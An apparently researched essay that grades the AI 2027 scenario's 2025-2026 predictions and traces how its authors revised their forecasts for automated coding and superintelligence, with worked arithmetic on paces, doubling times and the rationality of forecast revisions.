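The authors called progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. Agents had gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, based on Claude Opus 4.1's score. But *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, credited the same model with 80% that August, a gain of 8 points. The higher score apparently comes from letting the model make several attempts and submitting the one that looks best. The forecast of 85% did not specify the number of attempts, so even one of the scenario's most precise numbers lacked full resolution criteria.

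The time horizon has two grades because the authors had published a graph containing an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, among the trajectories that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which was the only version most readers had seen. The authors added that their newer model would have given a figure in between. By this measure, AI progress in 2025 was about on schedule relative to the model but behind schedule relative to the graph.

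The figure for uplift is the easiest to misread. Uplift here means how much AI helps a company's research on AI software, which nobody can observe directly. When an essay on the blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from the starting point, because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

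In a made-up example, a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 in April to 1.5 in December, but the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift grew by 0.2, as predicted, but a comparison of levels gives a pace of zero because the true December figure is the one the scenario gave for April. AI 2027's actual case was close to this, and Kokotajlo thought the authors were being "pretty harsh" on themselves. The level still matters for what comes next, since an AI that barely speeds up research can't start an intelligence explosion, however quickly it is improving.

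### Averaging the predictions

The authors estimated that, overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their averages by category ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The gap comes mostly from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. It gets 47% of the weight in a plain average, but would get 20% if the five topics in the grading (benchmarks, time horizon, money, uplift and computing power) counted equally. The authors preferred to weight by topic because they were fairly sure how much computing power companies would have. They were much less sure what AI that power would produce, and benchmarks and time horizons are more direct evidence of that.

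This reason is sensible but still a judgment. Grouping by category gives uplift as much weight as any other category, although it is the one quantity that rests on an educated guess and a starting point the authors have withdrawn. If the headline were a plain average of five equal categories, dropping uplift would raise it from 65% to about 77%, because (5 × 0.65 − 0.17) / 4 = 0.77. Using 1.04 instead of 0.66 for the time horizon would raise the same average by about 8 points. The authors made these choices after the results were in. They picked the less flattering average, which counts in their favor, but publishing the weights with the scenario in April 2025 would have fixed them before the results were known.

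### From a pace to a date

In the story, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. To slow it down, take the time from publication to each event and divide by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / pace

January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21 / 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, and 33 / 0.65 is about 51 months, which gives June 2029. These are the authors' "late-2027 to mid-2029". The same sum for the other averages gives:

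| Pace | Source of the pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of average moves the end of the takeoff by almost a year and a half. The end date also depends on when the takeoff starts. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move the start of the takeoff to March 2028.

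The authors then moved their result later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because a constant pace assumes that the inputs to progress will keep growing as fast as they did in 2025. Lifland told AXRP that neither spending on chips nor the number of researchers can keep rising at the current rate for more than a few years (he thought Anthropic had been at least tripling its research staff). If the inputs grow more slowly, each further step in ability takes longer.

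To estimate the effect, they used their AI Futures Model, which simulates how computing power and research labor turn into better AI. They first set the model so that the takeoff happened on the 65% dates with no slowdown in inputs. Then they restored the slowdown and recorded the new dates. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would make the dates earlier again.

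Even with this correction, extrapolating from nine months of data is fragile. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a commentary on later changes to forecasts, points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't simply adopt the result either. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

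### The claims without numbers

The authors also reviewed the 2025 chapters and judged most of the text to be on pace. Agents that book trips and order food appeared, but few people used them. Coding agents did better, and companies began paying a lot for them. In the scenario, people give these agents instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, which the authors thought had happened little.

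OpenBrain's lead was a clearer miss. In the story its competitors are three to nine months behind, but the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post added that companies also seemed to release their best models much sooner than in the story, where OpenBrain keeps them to itself for months. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. This is a serious omission, since much of the plot for 2027 depends on a company having AI that the public knows nothing about. (In April 2026 Anthropic did restrict a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations.)

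Some verdicts were generous. The passages on how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules were already true when the scenario came out, as the authors concede. They rated dangerous biological knowledge as "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had done this as a precaution. Anthropic, for instance, had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level, not that its model had reached it.

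### Outside graders

The first outside checks came within months and disagreed with each other. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), written in July, calculated that 13% of the time until the scenario's "geniuses in a datacenter" had passed, and disputed a prediction tracker's claim of "100% accuracy".

In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that events were running about a month behind the scenario, whose predictions for August had more or less come true by the end of September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on a computer-use test, against the scenario's 65%, and a few days later another system scored 70%. Readers objected that the test was a revised version of the one in the scenario, and that some of the best scores relied on many attempts per task.

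They also objected to the description "a month behind". The same lag sounds much larger as a percentage. The scenario came out in April, so an August prediction looked only four months ahead, and meeting it in September means that progress ran at 4/5, or 0.8, of the predicted pace. At a constant pace of 0.8, an event that the scenario puts in January 2027 would happen in about June. One commenter thought that some scores would arrive 40% to 50% later than predicted.

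Another kind of grader counts hits. One reader's tracker divides the scenario into 53 predictions and gives each a status, with AI agents gathering the evidence and the reader approving every change. In April 2026 the totals were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Without the 22 that are only emerging or not yet testable, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%. Either share could be reported as the overall result, but both ignore how hard each prediction was and count a detail the same as a turning point. The differences by topic are more informative than the total, because most of the predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while several about security and government had come true early.

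FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reported the same pattern that month. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had supplied independent forecasts for *AI 2027*, and its staff had found the story far-fetched. A year later they saw an "unnerving" number of parallels. In the story, AI becomes good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills in almost the same way. The story also has the Pentagon start contracting with the leading company in late 2026, and the real Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025.

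Other matches are looser. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines individual employees who sympathize with AI safety, which FutureSearch compares with the Pentagon labeling Anthropic, a whole company, a "supply chain risk". Both involve politics and safety, but a reader looking for misses could count this as one. China drives half the plot but was mostly absent from the year's events. According to the retrospective, a story is hard to evaluate for accuracy, because its author couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were. Despite the parallels, the retrospective's forecast for the superhuman coder moved by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

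Graders who compare the scenario with other forecasts, or with other data, reach opposite conclusions about its speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Progress therefore ran at between 0.33 and 1 times the pace they predicted. The 65% pace measured for *AI 2027* is near the middle of that range, so on this evidence the scenario was also too fast.

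Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that AI progresses much too fast in the scenario. Naam uses OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where tasks are messier than in benchmarks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete there with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than in the scenario or in extrapolations of METR's chart. If Naam is right, a pace calculated from benchmarks makes AI seem closer to doing a researcher's job than it is.

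### "Situational Awareness" after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness", a well-known predecessor to *AI 2027*. The long essay argues that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence might soon follow. Like *AI 2027*, it relies on extending trends in computing power and predicts that AI will take over AI research, but it presents its forecasts in an argument rather than a story.

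*How did Leopold do*, by Jamie Harris, evaluated Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026. The clearest miss was AI revenue, which Aschenbrenner had expected to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous estimate was $60 billion. Some readers thought this respectable for a forecast nearly two years old, since it was off by less than a factor of two.

In the comments, a reader posted a scorecard of the essay's main claims, which reached these verdicts at the two-year mark:

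| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and training methods improve at a steady rate | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of the forecast |
| Open-source AI fades, and secret methods give the US a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
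| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The best open models were three to six months behind the closed ones. One commenter replied that this was still a real gap, and that investors clearly thought closed models had an advantage. The scorecard's author had graded the claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and had also written that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict. Few graders of *AI 2027* have stated in advance what would reverse their verdicts.

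*AI 2027* made the same mistake about open models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), the leading companies in the scenario are a year or two ahead of the best open-source AI. Alexander did not consider this bold, because he thought it was already true and only assumed it would continue. The assumption matters to both works because stealing or guarding a model is worth less if rivals can download a nearly equal one a few months later.

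Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high, and *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for 2025 was slightly too low. *AI 2027* had the advantage of looking only nine months ahead, while Aschenbrenner was looking two years ahead.

In the scorecard, as in the gradings of *AI 2027*, the confirmed claims are about trends that were already visible, and the claims about AI transforming research, government and war are still open.

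### How much the early hits prove

Readers have objected from the start that the near part of the scenario is a poor guide to the far part. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In one, life carries on fairly normally until early 2027. In the other, AI jumps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work. The commenter thought *AI 2027* skipped the step between them, including the awkward parts of people's jobs that AI can't yet handle.

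One sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* wrote that his expectations about the technology hardly differed from the scenario's until the start of 2027, so correct predictions for 2025 gave him no reason to favour the scenario over his own view. He disagreed with it about whether Agent-2, the model OpenBrain is training in January 2027, could run AI research without needing humans.

The scenario's correct predictions support its view of AI only to the extent that they were less likely on the sceptical view. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the scenario's view is right. On that view, events in 2025 had an 80% chance of unfolding roughly as they did, and on the sceptical view they had a 70% chance. Seeing them multiplies the odds by 80/70, which raises the 20% to about 22%. If those events had been only 20% likely on the sceptical view, seeing them would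 have raised the 20% to 50%.

The Second Thoughts essay originally said that the two views did not diverge in their predictions until "strong AGI" arrived. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and the author softened the sentence to say that they do not diverge "much". Still, when the AI Futures Project published its grading, it expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

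### The end of 2026

The authors chose a few figures to watch for the end of 2026: annualized revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and an uplift of 1.9 in AI software research.

The leading AI company's annualized revenue looked likely to reach the scenario's $55 billion by the end of 2026. In about May, Second Thoughts put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, so the larger of the two had at least $30 billion. If the scenario's revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion a year later, it would be about $29 billion at the end of May. Kokotajlo and Lifland also said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. The lead may have shrunk since then. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Paul Christiano why revenue growth was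 slowing when METR said that progress had doubled (Zvi 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

The valuation is further from its target. In May, Lifland thought company values were about on trend, because OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, Anthropic was reportedly raising money at $900 billion, and the scenario's figure for April was $1 trillion. But to reach $2.5 trillion by December, a company worth $900 billion in May would have to nearly triple in seven months. The target is slightly uncertain, because Lifland, looking back at the scenario, found a figure of $3 trillion for December 2026.

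Uplift had the worst grade in February, and it may have improved the most. METR's November estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace of improvement, is near the scenario's 1.9. But the scenario's figure covers only software, meaning better training methods, which AI 2027 treats as about half of all progress. With the other half unchanged, an uplift of 1.9 would speed up progress as a whole by (1.9 + 1) / 2, or about 1.45 times. METR's central estimate would therefore put reality ahead of the scenario if AI's help with research caused the whole speedup, but more computing power and more staff could also explain part of it.

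The time horizon is even harder to check. The authors gave two figures for the end of 2026, about three working weeks at an 80% success rate from their original model and about a year from a trajectory they made by hand in the newer one. METR's tasks are too short to measure either reliably.

In the scenario's last chapter for 2026, the stock market also rises 30% over the year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Anyone can check the stock market figure in January 2027.

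## How the AI 2027 authors revised their dates, April 2025 to November 2026

While graders compared *AI 2027* with events, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues kept publishing their own probabilities. Over nineteen months they moved their dates later by years, then earlier by years.

The dates are for several milestones. In December 2025, the Automated Coder (AC) replaced the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. An AC is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that the company would rather rely on entirely than have a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. When Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for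 "AGI", they mean TED-AI.

The table gives their medians, from the record that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 and from its later updates.

| Forecast made | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland | TED-AI, Kokotajlo | TED-AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | – | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
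| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |

In November 2026 the team switched its main forecast to SAR, and everyone's median fell in 2027.

### The first model and titotal's critique

With *AI 2027*, the team published two versions of a model that estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could handle tasks long enough to count as a superhuman coder's work. The other forecast when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between doing well on that test and doing the real job.

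The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had left things out. FutureSearch said 2032.

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique. He wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on it, and he thought this one had neither. His main target was the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. In that part of the model, the first doubling took about four and a half months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is then

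4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite by about the start of 2029. The sum includes neither the length of task that AI could do in 2025 nor the length that counts as a superhuman coder, so a starting horizon of one second would give the same final date as one of an hour.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) gives two arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches one. Second, a 2,000-year task probably requires much the same skills as a 1,000-year task, while a two-minute task may require skills that a one-minute task doesn't. The first argument shows only that growth must speed up eventually, not that it has begun to or that 10% is the right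 figure. Lifland conceded that the reasoning had been underdeveloped at publication, but after more thought he wanted to give faster-than-exponential growth more weight than the original 45%.

titotal was also right about a bug. The model overstated how much AI was already speeding up research, and when run backwards it fitted the past badly. Fixing this moved the median for the superhuman coder about nine months later. All the corrections, including some by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings, and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

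Lifland and titotal also disagreed about whether to publish such models at all. titotal declined to offer an alternative because he thought a precise yearly forecast would only make people overconfident, and he recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, he argued, has to pay now for a career that AI might make worthless, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. He also considered "extreme uncertainty" too vague to guide such a decision, because it could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years or a real chance in the next three.

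Both sides have a point, but a median that moves by more than two years when people check the code is a weak guide to any particular year. It is better evidence that 2027 was possible, which is all the team needed for its scenario.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model in December. It simulates a leading AI company through three stages.

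In the first stage, AI gradually automates coding. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder. It then adjusts the trend because computing power and staff can't keep growing at the current rate, and because AI itself helps with research.

The second stage runs from AC to SAR. By this point AI does the coding, and progress depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

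In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's ability takes less time than the last. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. But the settings are uncertain, and doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

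The team gives each setting a range of values and runs many simulations, each using values drawn at random from those ranges. The model's probability that AC arrives by a given date is the fraction of simulations in which it has arrived by then. Only some of the ranges come from data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses.

With median settings, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model put it in December 2031, between three and five years later. The five-year difference breaks down as follows:

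| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various settings, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

Slow progress in the real world accounts for only about 0.6 years of this (included in the first row). Most of the rest came from correcting the model. For example, in the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software kept improving twice as fast forever. The team hadn't noticed it was making this assumption, which is wrong because the easy ideas run out.

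Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his AC median from late 2030, the model's date with his settings, to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had. Kokotajlo felt that AC couldn't be more than five years away, but mostly followed the model. He widened his distribution in both directions, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

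### The reported postponement

The critic Gary Marcus and several newspapers treated the new dates as a postponement. The Guardian wrote in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that the articles had confused its old mode with its new medians, and that some had attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo although it used Lifland's settings.

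The reply is correct but incomplete. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved back two or three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's three or four, from 2031 to the start of 2035. A few months of the delay were only the usual drift of a median as time passes. The newspapers exaggerated a real change, and the team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

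Most of the delay in the forecast came from corrections to the forecasting model. The larger misunderstanding, which a reader would get from the headlines, was that disappointing AI progress had caused the delay.

### April 2026: three guesses and a date

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their medians forward by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo had changed two settings. He shortened the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, because METR had revised its measurements and new models had kept up the fast trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

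As a simplified illustration of these changes, suppose that the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026 and that a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a one-year horizon then takes about 11 doublings (log₂ 2,000), and reaching three years takes about 12.6 (log₂ 6,000). The last column uses the old assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed for AC | First doubling | AC if doublings stay the same length | AC if doublings get shorter |
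|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | October 2031 | May 2029 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | January 2031 | February 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | March 2030 | June 2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | August 2029 | April 2028 |

Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves about 1.6 doublings. At the old doubling time, that brings AC forward by about nine months if doublings stay the same length, but by less than three months if they get shorter, because the last ones are then short. The change in doubling time has about twice as much effect as the change in requirement in the first case, and four times as much in the second. The choice between the last two columns has more effect than either change, shifting the date by between sixteen months and two and a half years.

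There is much more evidence about some of these three guesses than others. METR measures the doubling time, at least for tasks of up to about 16 hours. Nobody can measure what horizon an Automated Coder needs until one exists, and in December Kokotajlo had wondered whether the answer was one month or 100 years. He based his reduction to one year on how good a particular model seemed.

Whether growth speeds up is partly an empirical question, but recent data fit more than one answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of faster progress since 2023. For those three, a pair of straight lines did best, which suggests a single change of speed, apparently when companies began training models to reason at length, rather than continuous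 acceleration. Kokotajlo had leaned toward the same view in December, and he expected growth to slow again once that kind of training had used up most of the available computing power. In his model, switching to a purely exponential trend and keeping his other settings moved AC five years later, to 2034.

### August 2026: uplift and revenue

By August the team was unhappy with basing the forecast on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and they added two other methods. Brendan Halstead, a colleague of the other two, was publishing his own dates for the first time.

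The first, which they preferred, is based on coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. They assumed that it doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The quantity must then grow from 1 to 19:

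log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, counting from August 2026.

The target is clearer than it would be for a time horizon, but the starting point is disputed. METR's measurements of uplift ranged from 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were biased downwards, while Anthropic staff put their own uplift at 4 on average in a survey. The estimate of 2 lay between these. With a start of 1.2, the quantity has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which delays the date by a year to May 2029. The doubling time also rests mostly on staff surveys. Kokotajlo argued that even if Anthropic's employees overestimate their uplift, the doubling time will still be right as long as the exaggeration isn't growing. He chose five months instead of the 3.5 that the surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

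The second method relates revenue to AI ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score across many tests. The leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising about 15 points a year. Each forecaster guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have and extended the curve to that level. They assumed slower revenue growth than Anthropic's recent tenfold a year, because they didn't expect that pace to last.

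Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. He had chosen his settings without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. But it is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because the methods are three ways of setting the same quantity in one model (the amount of training needed for AC), and his guesses went into all of them. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously choosing settings to fit its existing views, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his own settings.

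The final AC distributions were very different:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on LessWrong pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median put AGI less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". The two use the same model, work in the same office and share most of their evidence, so the remaining gap comes from differences in judgment.

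From August, the team also assumed that AI would progress as fast as technically possible. Before then, it was unclear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. A forecast that assumes no such slowdown should be earlier than one that allows for it, so the April and August dates are not strictly comparable.

### November 2026: a surprise from inside Anthropic

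METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the report's main finding that the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the reason. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

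Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They estimated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after a year and a half in which most measures had been behind it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

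All of them now expected SAR in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Kokotajlo's median had been about the end of 2028, and Lifland's about 2030. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

They estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
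| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But they all depend on one company's disclosures about itself, so their agreement is little evidence that those disclosures are a good guide.

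The last method discards almost all of the model's simulations and forecasts from the few that matched METR's estimate for November. This is appropriate if the model is sound and only its settings were off, but if the model is wrong, the remaining simulations may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error and reached no strong conclusion. In another test, they required the simulations to have a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 as well. This moved the dates later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7.

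### Objections to the November dates

Few outsiders can check the evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important part of METR's report, saying it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is alarmed by the findings, said the debate urgently needed much more concrete evidence of better quality.

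In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) was less comfortable with METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer. He thought more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration, and METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute. If he is right, AI contributed less to the acceleration and the 1.7 figure is too high.

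His other objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, an AI that can do AI research soon becomes able to do everything else. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this, because an AI may need data from law, medicine or factories that it can't get by doing AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its report shouldn't change their minds. The team has long been less sure of this part of the model too, and in December it described the translation from AI research ability to general ability as very rough.

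In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam disputes the measurements of AI's current ability. According to Google's own data, AI inside the company could do tasks of about nine minutes at an 80% success rate. The figure for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it upwards because researchers had set some unclear or impossible tasks. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure, and those in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long.

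A gap of this size need not delay the milestones much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take twenty months at four months each. Kokotajlo's dates already account for part of the gap, because his requirement of a one-year horizon allows for benchmark tasks being easier than real work. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap at OpenAI grew from June to October. If it keeps growing, the model's doubling time is wrong. But this record is short and covers only one company, and METR's strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a different company, which has published nothing comparable.

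Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His complaint was about timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published its own estimate of a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a forecaster who made a large update in November must have made a mistake earlier. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

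That is too strong as a general rule, since an outside check can be worth far more than a company's claims about itself. The team also had reason to be careful, because staff reports of uplift are unreliable. But the August forecast gave almost no weight to a possibility that Anthropic's own estimate nearly confirmed a month later, which suggests the model's range was too narrow.

### Were the revisions rational?

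Revising a forecast isn't a mistake in itself, but a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision. Someone who expects to put the probability of an event at 60% next month should put it at 60% today.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this principle into a test. It compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty disappears. The movement from one forecast to the next is the squared change, and the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average:

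expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

To see why, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. If changes are unpredictable, q equals p on average. The average of (q − p)² then equals the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), equals the same amount.

Suppose someone forecasts the same event four times, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6.

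| Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | – | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The forecaster has changed their mind a great deal (movement adds up to 0.50) and is less certain than at the start (uncertainty has risen by 0.08). Over many questions, this pattern would suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news.

A single path proves little, because the rule holds only on average. A rational forecaster can follow this path. At 0.2, the next piece of news might have a 40% chance of raising the forecast to 0.5 and a 60% chance of ruling the event out. At 0.5, it might have a 5/9 chance of lowering the forecast to 0.1 and a 4/9 chance of confirming the event. At 0.1, it might have a 1/6 chance of raising the forecast to 0.6 and a 5/6 chance of ruling the event out. At each step, the possible new forecasts average out to the current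 one, and the whole path has a probability of 0.4 × 5/9 × 1/6, or 1 in 27. Other paths can have as much movement, but average movement from a start of 0.2 can't exceed 0.16, so at most 32% of rational forecasters (0.16 / 0.50) would move by 0.50 or more.

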